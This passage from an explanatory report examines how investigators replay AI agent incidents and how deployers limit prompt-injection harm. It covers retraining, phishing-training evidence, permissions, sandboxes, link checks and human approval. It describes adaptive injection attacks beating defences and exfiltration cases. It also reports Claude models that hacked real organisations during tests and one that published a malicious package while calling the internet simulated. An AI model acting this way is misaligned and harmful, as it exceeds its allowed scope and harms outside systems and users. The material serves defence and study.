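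A fair comparison uses models that the employer could have used at the time, for a similar price and purpose. A model released later can show what is now possible, but not what the employer should have done. The attacker may also have refined the message against model A, which would make the other models look safer than they would be against messages written for them. If most of the models fail, that excuses the employer's choice of model, but not the decision to give any model access to payroll and outgoing mail.

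### When a replay is out of reach

Investigators can't always test the model involved in an incident, because developers withdraw models, sometimes because of the incident itself. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated the Hugging Face incident, it could not query the model most involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved and to have complete transcripts or environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Tests on a related model can suggest an explanation, but they don't establish what the original would have done.

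Outside services also make an incident hard to replay. A web page may have changed since the incident, or the replayed agent may make a request that the original never made, so there is no recorded response to give it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests using a language model to simulate the missing results. This lets the replay continue, but the agent is then responding partly to invented results.

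Reasoning traces are a good source of hypotheses about why an agent acted, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning behind an action. The action alone is no more conclusive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 once made up search results after testers had planted defamatory stories about Anthropic among the real ones. This looked like deception, but on closer study Anthropic found that the model had treated the stories as a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore.

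### A case without a manipulator

In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had planted instructions. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration at the company that built the tests.

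Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models. It listed the missing defenses as an advance check of every route to the internet, live monitoring of the logs, and limits in the prompt on where to search. It also described as encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company.

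Anthropic revised that judgment in September, after a longer investigation that included replays. It still named the configuration error as the proximate cause and believed that isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But it also found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its reasoning trace, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and in July Anthropic took this to be what the model believed. For the September assessment, researchers showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident,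 the model had clearly said that a result came from a real system only three times, for about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the moment the model committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, as often as before. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from using that route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model's statements about its surroundings were therefore a poor guide to its actions. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

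The encouraging result from July also looks weaker now. Anthropic had based its optimism on one run. When researchers replayed the newest model from the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so the original run may have been lucky.

Anthropic also ran the substitution test, giving nine of its models the next turn at the decisive moments. Just before the PyPI upload, Mythos 5 held back about 23 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the nine. Most of the others held back in more than half of the runs, and two did every time. This supports a finding about Mythos 5 in particular. At the decisive moment in the newest model's run, that model and two others almost never held back, while two older ones did in about 85 percent of runs, so a model's ranking depended on the situation. Anthropic cautions that each substitute continued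 another model's work for a single turn, which is not a reliable guide to how it would behave on its own.

The assessment found no single root cause in training, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. This finding is about the model, but like a good system finding, it includes a condition and the people who could have changed it.

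Anthropic was investigating its own models, so it had access that outsiders rarely get and a stake in the result. It has agreed to let METR examine the transcripts and interview its staff for an initial eight weeks.

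## Is retraining a model like awareness training for staff?

If replays show that one model obeys injected text far more often than other models, the natural recommendation is to retrain it. Companies have long taken a similar approach with staff, sending employees on a course when they fall for phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Reason listed retraining among the remedies of the person approach, and the results of these courses give some support to his doubts. Whether those results apply to AI models depends on how similar the two kinds of training are.

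### How well training works on people

The most detailed evidence comes from an eight-month randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, which Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. The organization sent more than 19,500 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails. Employees who clicked the link saw a page of advice about phishing, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message.

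Across the ten emails, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy. Training barely changed the click rate for the vacation email, which was 31.0 percent in the control group and between 29.9 and 32.0 percent in the trained groups. By the end of the trial, 56 percent of all staff had clicked at least once.

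More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and staff completed less than a quarter of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital also required an annual course with material from KnowBe4, which sells security training. Staff who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as staff who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

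*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Among trained employees, 10.5 percent clicked, compared with 9.8 percent of untrained employees. The title is a little stronger than the evidence, because regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone and only 462 people went untrained. With a group that small, the results are compatible with anything from a benefit of about 2 percentage points to a harm of about 3.5, so they do not rule out the small benefit that Ho and colleagues measured. There were also signs that training reduced clicks on the most convincing emails.

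Some evidence is more favorable to training. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster by Rozema and Davis, reported that interactive training raised the reporting of suspicious emails by 37 percent, but in their full study, 9.9 percent of staff reported the email with interactive training and 8.9 percent without training, a difference that chance could explain. Ho and colleagues list many laboratory studies with good results. They suggest that this is because volunteers in a laboratory pay attention to the material, and because researchers without a control group can mistake a run of easier emails for progress.

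Training can even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment with about 14,000 employees. Those offered voluntary training after clicking on a phishing email later fell for more phishing than those who got none. The finding applies to that way of delivering training, which was common in the industry. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up by the same team found that training helped slightly, but that emails that only warned of consequences worked just as well, so staff may have needed reminders more than teaching.

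Ho and colleagues think a hospital with limited money would do better to spend it on technical measures than on training. For example, a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine site still protects an employee who falls for a fake one. Rozema and Davis would keep training as one of several protections.

### A warning in the standing instructions

The easiest equivalent of awareness training for an agent is a sentence in its standing instructions, such as a rule to treat the contents of emails as information, never as orders. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is closer to a notice above an employee's desk than to a course.

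In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two refined versions of this idea. One marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents with tools such as email and calendars. AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent. But an automated search that kept revising the attacks based on the results succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. Participants in an online contest found hundreds more attacks that worked.

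A deployer's instructions can still greatly affect how well a model catches everyday phishing. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) gave 11 models ten different sets of standing instructions and had them decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, let through less than 1 percent of the phishing emails when its instructions prioritized security and 97 percent when they prioritized efficiency.

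More specific instructions sometimes made the models worse at catching phishing. Litvak wrote instructions that directed the models to particular warning signs, mainly whether a link's address matched the sender's. The best combination of model and instructions caught 93.7 percent of the phishing and wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of legitimate mail. But on phishing emails that passed the address check, the share that models caught with this kind of instruction fell by up to half. Of the wrong decisions that came with a full explanation, 98 percent used reasoning consistent with the misleading sign. The models had followed instructions that were wrong for these emails. Some models that had done well with general advice caught up to 19 percentage points less phishing when given a narrow rule.

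Litvak's emails were written to deceive people and contained no instructions for an AI, so the rates do not apply to prompt injection. The rates do show how much worse a good model can perform when a deployer adds a careless sentence about speed.

### Training on example attacks

A developer can also retrain the model. Developers usually collect inputs that contain planted instructions, pair each with the response they want, such as finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instructions, and adjust the model's parameters until it produces that response more often. They hope the model will then resist attacks that were not in the collection.

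Nasr and colleagues tested two models trained in roughly this way against prompt injection. One was Meta SecAlign, from the same family as the SecAlign model that sent so many unwanted replies in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the automated search reached 96 percent. Adaptive attacks on the other model, StruQ, succeeded in every case the team tried.

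Most of the twelve defenses in the study, which also included filters and protections against users who try to talk a model out of its rules, failed more than 90 percent of the time. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, assumed an attacker with ample computing power who could see how the target responded. The stranger who emailed the payroll assistant could not see how the employer's systems responded. But a stranger who knows which model the employer uses can often buy access to the same one and practice there.

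### Attack-and-retrain cycles

A developer using a fixed collection of attacks stops learning once it has used them all. OpenAI tries to avoid this by automating the attacker. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the process for the company's browser agent as a cycle.

1. OpenAI trains a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, in which the attacking model gets a reward when an attack succeeds.
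2. The attacking model finds a new class of attack, sometimes one that unfolds over many steps.
3. OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent's model to resist it, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other defenses as well.
4. The attacking model starts again on the updated version.

Nasr and colleagues give a reason to expect more from training on fresh attacks than from training on a fixed collection. In earlier research on image-recognition models, training gave real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack the developers had generated.

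Anthropic publishes the most detailed recent figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *Section 8*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the older Opus 4.6, and The Decoder gives results for later models.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a desktop computer, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Mythos Preview | Operating a desktop computer, one attempt | 0.43% |
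| Opus 4.6 | Web browsing, share of test environments breached | 80.41% |
| Mythos Preview | Web browsing, share of test environments breached | 0.68% (1 of 148) |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |

The drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is far too large to be luck, and much larger than any effect in the phishing trials. The figures don't separate the effect of training against injection from that of the newer model's greater general ability. Even with a score of zero in 129 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as about 2 percent if the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet.

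The rate at which attacks succeed against a model also depends on the setting. Superalign reports that 18 percent of single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded on a desktop, while none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. These figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark, and in November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of a successor.

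OpenAI has published less that a deployer could use. Its system card for GPT-5.2 includes scores on prompt injection tests, but VentureBeat points out that it does not break them down by type of agent or show what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. For OpenAI's and Google's models, outside tests are more informative.

### An independent test across developers

In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) put six models from different developers in charge of a simulated inbox. The emails contained persuasive but false requests, with no commands to ignore earlier instructions and no fake system messages. They counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click a link or hand over information, or drafted an unsafe reply.

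All six agents safely handled every phishing email from older public collections. Tan and colleagues then had a language model write new emails and revise its approach based on each agent's reactions. They scored failures from 0 (safe) to 1, weighting missed phishing emails at 50%, compliance at 30%, and errors in telling phishing from harmless mail at 20%. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus went from 0.12 on the first new emails to 0.95 on the revised ones. Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 also did much worse, though Grok and GPT failed to detect emails more often than they complied with them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still handled the revised emails well.

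Next, Tan and colleagues wrote one general recipe from what had worked and tested it on nine models whose reactions they had not used to write it. Four of them detected fewer than 10 percent of the resulting emails and complied with more than 45 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67 percent and complied with 8 percent, while GPT-5.4 detected 25 percent and complied with 17 percent.

Many of these percentages appear to rest on about a dozen emails, so the exact figures mean little. Anthropic's models also wrote the emails and judged how realistic they were, which may have affected Sonnet 5's results. The large differences between models are more credible, as is the finding that a perfect record on old phishing did not predict how an agent would treat new phishing. Urgent and authoritative emails, the kind that staff courses warn about, fooled the agents less often than emails that read like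 part of ordinary, ongoing work.

### Comparing the two feature by feature

| Feature | Training staff | Retraining a model |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Fades within months | Lasts as long as the version does |
| Reach | Each person has to learn separately | Every copy of the new version changes at once |
| Measurement | Slow, and each test may alter the person | Fast and repeatable |
| Side effects | Lost time, stress, false reports | Refused requests, unreported attacks |
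| Attackers who adapt | Have to practice on people, who may report them | Can practice on their own copy |
| Weaknesses | Differ from person to person | Nearly identical in every copy |
| Who can apply it | The employer | Usually only the developer |

Retraining has a clear advantage in the first two rows. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which staff had forgotten what they learned after four or five months, and one in which they had forgotten it after a month. A model's parameters do not change between uses, but the next version can lose an ability if the developer changes the training, so a deployer should repeat its tests after every update. As for reach, a simulated phishing email in San Diego trained only the people who clicked on it, a median of 10 percent of staff.

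A model is easier to test than staff because a developer can run the same test thousands of times without earlier runs affecting later ones. But the choice of test can distort the results for both. Rozema and Davis found click rates of 7.0 percent for easy phishing emails and 15.0 percent for hard ones, so a company can get a better score by sending easy emails. A developer who tests only against a fixed list of attacks can unintentionally get a misleading score in the same way.

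Hardening an agent can disrupt legitimate work. An assistant that treats every request in an email as an attack is safe but useless. When Litvak gave different models the same permission to override a rule, the rate of wrongly blocked mail rose by 2.6 percentage points with one model and by 65 points with another. After he penalized such errors, only 4 of his 110 combinations of model and instructions still looked fit to deploy. These results concern instructions, but retraining can have side effects too. SecAlign, for instance, told the user about fewer attacks than the ordinary version of the same model.

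The analogy is least reliable for weaknesses that all copies of a model share. Suppose 10,000 companies each receive one message, and each message has a 1 percent chance of success. If employees read the messages and react independently, about 100 companies will lose something. If 10,000 copies of one model read them under the same conditions, the average loss may be the same, but in the extreme case a given message fools either every copy or none. An attacker with a private copy can test messages on it, discard the roughly 99 in 100 that fail, and send one that works.

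Differences between people also protect them as a group. In Rozema and Davis's study, 17 simulated emails drew both clicks and reports, and somebody reported 9 of them before anybody clicked. In a real attack, security staff could then have removed the email from other inboxes. If all of a company's agents run on the same model, one agent is unlikely to catch and report an email that fools the others. The company can reduce this risk by using different models, though Tan and colleagues found that emails developed against one model often worked on others.

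### Reason's premise and who can change a model

Reason defended the system approach by arguing that nobody can change the human condition, but managers can change the conditions in which people work. Models are different because their developers, at least, can change what they are like. The drop in the success rate from 17.8 percent to 0.43 percent in the same kind of test reflects such a change.

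For a developer, retraining a model is a design change. It resembles Chapanis's changes to the B-17's controls more than a poster telling pilots to be careful. This is easy to miss because the word "retraining" is also used for staff. A hospital that retrains a nurse hopes that the nurse will remember the training and make an effort. A developer that retrains a model replaces one component with another and can measure the difference before anyone uses the new model. An investigator who takes the system approach therefore has no reason to leave the developer's training out of the recommendations.

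Further training makes a model less likely to confuse data with instructions, but has not eliminated this error. In this respect, current models are somewhat like staff, who can still make mistakes after awareness training.

Deployers are in the position that Reason described. Most use a model that runs on the developer's servers, and they cannot change its parameters. They can choose among versions, rewrite the standing instructions, and set the tools and permissions. A deployer that runs a model with published parameters, such as LLaMA, can retrain it, but needs attack examples, computing power and a way to check that the result is better. The one big exception is that a deployer can switch to a more resistant model much more easily than a hospital can replace its nurses.

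If an employer's report on the payroll leak recommends "retrain the model", the employer is asking another company to act, and that company may take months or decline. The request is more likely to be useful if the employer sends the developer the recorded message and the replay results. In the meantime the assistant can still mail out the payroll file, so the report also needs a recommendation that the employer's own administrators can carry out.

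### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the results of the others. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1 percent and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
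|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Each time a developer cuts the attack success rate to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success. That is valuable if messages are expensive or somebody notices the failures, but much less so if the attacker can send thousands of messages for free and unnoticed. If an agent refuses an attack without reporting it, the attacker can simply try again.

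Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. Gray Swan measured a 4.7 percent success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.5. From that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. For Opus 4.6 on a desktop, an 18 percent rate for one attempt should make success almost certain long before 200 attempts, but Superalign reports nearly 80 percent without safeguards and over 50 percent with them.

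The formula overestimates the chance of success here because a test mixes situations that are easy to exploit with others that are hard. The first few attempts succeed in the easy ones, and further attempts keep failing in the rest. In an extreme case, an average rate of 1 percent could mean that one deployment in a hundred always obeys injected text and the other 99 never do. A hundred attempts against one randomly chosen deployment would then have a 1 percent chance of success instead of the 63 percent the formula gives.

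It can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn from their failures. Nasr and colleagues measured a success rate of 1 percent with fixed attacks, but above 95 percent once the attacks could adapt. For the same reason, a deployer cannot calculate its own risk over a year from a rate in a system card. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts might stay near 2 percent after 1,500 if only a few scenarios are exploitable at all, or rise to about 87 percent if every scenario is slightly exploitable. Only a longer test with attackers who adapt would show which estimate is closer.

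### How far to rely on training

KnowBe4, whose annual course made no measurable difference in San Diego, says that AI agents need security training too. It sells such training, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the idea has some merit. Simulated attacks taught the hospital's staff very little, but they are a good way for a deployer to test how its agent behaves with its own instructions and tools. However, an outside company cannot retrain a model that runs on the developer's servers. It can offer a deployer better instructions, tests and filters, but in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks usually got past both instructions and filters.

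OpenAI can retrain its models, but it also builds controls that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It reports that safety training stops most known attempts to extract information from ChatGPT, but it cannot count thefts that nobody noticed. According to The Decoder, the company admits that firm guarantees against injection are "challenging" but is optimistic that finding attacks and responding quickly will greatly reduce the risk over time.

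OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to lie successfully, so it also limits how much the worker can refund. The Decoder calls OpenAI's broader comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It is misleading about training, because a company can't update all its workers overnight and a swindler can't rehearse on an exact copy of one, whereas both are possible with AI models. The case for a refund limit still holds, because it requires only that the worker, human or artificial, will sometimes be deceived.

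OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or cost-effective. An employer may well pick a cheaper model for routine work such as inbox summaries, and the best figures in a system card would then describe a model the employer does not use.

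## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Employers choose which model to use, and they also decide what the agent can do when an attack succeeds. Occupational safety has a standard order for such decisions. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US government's workplace safety institute, ranks five kinds of protection by how well they generally work. NIOSH prefers the first three because they need little human action, whereas instructions and protective equipment require constant effort from workers and supervisors.

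| Level | In a workplace | For the payroll assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Stop using a toxic chemical | Remove the mail tool or the access to payroll |
| Substitute | Switch to plant-based printing ink | Use a tool that saves drafts but cannot send them, or a more resistant model |
| Engineer | Install barriers or ventilation | Block company files from going to outside addresses; isolate the agent's machine |
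| Instruct | Train workers, rotate jobs | Add a rule to the standing instructions; have the employee approve each message |
| Protect | Issue gloves and respirators | Screen incoming mail for suspicious text |

The comparison is inexact in places. If the hazard is the stranger's text, the employer can eliminate it only by keeping the assistant away from outside mail, which defeats the purpose of an inbox summary. If the hazard is the agent's ability to send files out, the employer can eliminate it in the settings. The last row fits worst, because a respirator protects the person wearing it, while a mail filter protects people on the payroll who may not know the agent exists. An attacker, unlike a toxic chemical, also looks for gaps in the controls.

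Human approval depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. It is easy to misclassify as an engineering control because software enforces the pause.

### Removing tools and permissions

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), by six security agencies from five countries, describes what can happen without least privilege. In its invented example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then do everything the agent can, including approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

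David C passes on a rule for deciding which permissions a task needs, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Whenever a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger in the payroll case could not open the payroll folder or send mail as the employee, so the assistant should be unable to do either while the stranger's message is in its input. Taken literally, the rule would also require the assistant to summarize the stranger's message in a separate run, because the stranger could not read the employee's other mail. An employer might reasonably skip the separate run if the assistant cannot send anything out.

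Removing one tool achieves little if another can do the same job. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open certain protected files with its file reader, but in a demonstration by PromptArmor it read one through the command line, as Willison recounts in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Also, if the software checks permissions only when the agent starts, the agent can keep using access that the employer has since withdrawn.

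### Short-lived, narrow credentials

An agent's tools use a credential, such as a token, to access a mail server or database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC advises deployers to give agents the minimum access for the shortest time, use temporary credentials, and withdraw any extra access once the task is finished.

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a copied credential, which would have mattered at Cline. It doesn't stop an agent that misuses its own credential straight away, as the payroll assistant did. Narrowing the credential's scope helps in that case, because a credential that can only read one inbox can't send mail, even before it expires.

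Willison suggests giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs little. The six agencies also want each agent to have its own identity and keys, so that an administrator can cut off one agent without stopping the others.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three, such as the payroll assistant, can read a stranger's instructions, find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops that attack.

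Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed four months later. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. The rule applies to a whole session because a planted instruction stays in the agent's input and can influence everything that follows, until a new session starts with an empty input.

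Meta describes three ways to protect an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders (B and C), though this depends on nobody hijacking those senders' accounts. It can work without real private data, for example in a test environment (A and C). Or it can read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). The payroll assistant would lose least under the third option, since it doesn't need to send mail to summarize an inbox.

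An agent can also change its configuration partway through a task. It might search the web first and then open internal files, provided that the software cuts off outside communication before the agent opens them and doesn't restore it during that session.

The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers*, where he welcomes Meta's rule for also covering agents that change things. An agent can delete a database without sending anything anywhere. Meta's diagram originally labeled the combination of A and C "safe". Willison, posting as simonw, objected in a forum comment on *New prompt injection papers* that this pair can do harm without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and posts replies from a company's account could publish a libel. Meta later changed the label, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least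 privilege, not a substitute.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if someone supervises it, while Willison wants to remove one of the three. He thinks outside communication is usually the easiest to remove. Even that is hard to remove completely, because opening a web address or loading an image also sends data out.

### Isolating the agent's machine

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a program can read and which machines it can contact. These limits apply whatever text the model produces. UT Austin's course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compare four safeguards against one attack, in which a hostile comment in a code contribution leads a coding agent to upload the programmer's private key.

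- A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the project, does nothing. Restoring files does not bring back a stolen key.
- A permission prompt displays the upload command, which helps only if the programmer reads it.
- A file sandbox prevents the agent from reading the key, because the key is outside the project folder.
- A network sandbox blocks the upload, because the destination is not an approved one.

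A network sandbox usually needs a list of approved destinations, but attackers can sometimes receive data at one of them. Willison describes two cases. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which security researchers registered and used to receive customer data. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, and in a demonstration the agent uploaded a user's files to the attacker's account there.

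Isolation also depends on somebody setting it up correctly. OpenClaw can run each session's tools in a separate container, but only if the user turns this on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* quotes OpenClaw's documentation as calling it "not a perfect security boundary". In the security tests that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet but were not.

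### Checking what leaves

OpenAI examines its agents with source-and-sink analysis, a method from older software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending a message. In the payroll case, the inbox was the source and the mail tool was the sink.

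OpenAI's Safe Url checks one such sink, the opening of web addresses. An address can contain data as well as a destination, and the site that receives the request can record the whole address. An attacker can try to make an agent open an address that includes, for example, the title of a private document. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check works.

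1. A crawler with no access to users' accounts or conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it. An address that already existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data.
4. If it isn't there, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user and waits for a decision.

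OpenAI says it did not simply use a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Safe Url also raises false alarms. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*.

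Address checks can also miss a leak that is spread over several requests. Anthropic let Claude open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website where the sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had opened. OpenAI promises only that its check prevents an agent from quietly leaking data through the address itself, not that a page is truthful or free of planted instructions.

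For the payroll assistant, the equivalent check would hold any message that carries a company file to an outside address.

### A limit on refunds

A limit on refunds can cap a company's losses even when every lie succeeds. In OpenAI's example, a customer service worker can issue refunds but will sometimes believe a lying customer. Suppose the payment software refuses any refund above $50 and stops after 20 refunds a day (these figures are invented). The company can then lose at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day, however often customers fool the worker.

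Now suppose the company sets no limit but switches to a model that attackers fool a tenth as often. If attackers send *n* requests a day, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each asks for *a* dollars, the expected daily loss is *n* × *p* × *a* dollars.

| Fraudulent requests per day | No limit, 10% succeed | No limit, 1% succeed | With the limit, any success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests for $500 | $10,000 | $1,000 | At most $1,000 |
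| 2,000 requests for $500 | $100,000 | $10,000 | At most $1,000 |
| 2,000 requests for $5,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | At most $1,000 |

The better model cuts the expected loss to a tenth in every row, but attackers can cancel that out by sending ten times as many requests or asking for ten times as much. They can't cancel out the limit this way. The company gains most by using both. With the limit and a success rate of 1 percent, 200 requests a day for $50 each would cost it about $100 a day.

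A daily limit of 20 refunds and $1,000 works only if the payment software enforces it and counts refunds from all copies of the agent together. If 30 copies each have their own allowance, the company can lose $30,000 a day. Even $1,000 a day adds up to $365,000 a year if nobody investigates why the agent keeps reaching its limit. Attackers who use up the 20 refunds also leave none for genuine customers that day.

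Limits on amounts suit payments and other losses that come in small units, but not private data such as a payroll file. A single message can disclose the whole file and, according to UT Austin's slides, "disclosure has no undo", so the barrier has to work the first time.

### When human approval stops harm

Meta, OpenAI and the six agencies all recommend human approval for at least some risky actions. The most detailed evidence on how well this works concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent in August.

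Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

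The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful in their real jobs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace permission prompts with an automated check. But its usage data suggest that many people find the prompts a nuisance, as a quarter of interactive sessions began with them switched off.

Users were much more critical when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, rejecting 39 percent. Many of those rejections may have been about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, they suggest that people examine a request when such requests are fairly rare and they can see what approval will lead to.

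User approval has a reasonable chance of stopping harm if the requests are infrequent, the screen shows the real consequence, and the user knows enough to judge it. For example, a user is more likely to catch a problem when a monthly prompt shows that the payroll file is about to go to an unfamiliar outside address than when "Allow this action?" appears for the fortieth time that morning.

In that second case, the deployer has made the employee responsible for a danger that the deployer could have removed. After a leak, the log would show that the employee clicked "yes", and an investigator who considered only that last act would record a user error. Whether the employee would also be legally at fault is a separate question. For prevention, the better finding is that the design relied on a tired person to catch one bad request among dozens of good ones.

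UT Austin's slides advise programmers to decide in advance which permission prompts must never become routine. In their suggested settings, a coding agent can read and edit project files freely, must ask before publishing code or installing software, and can connect only to approved network destinations.

### Replacing the tired user with a second model

Anthropic's automated check uses another model to review risky actions before they happen. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text planted there can't influence it directly. In the comparison with the 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with this check, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

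In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. Usually it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The results on prompt injection are better. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts against Claude models with the check switched on, and none succeeded. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the attacks had been optimized against an older model. An attacker who adapts to the current model and its reviewer might do better.

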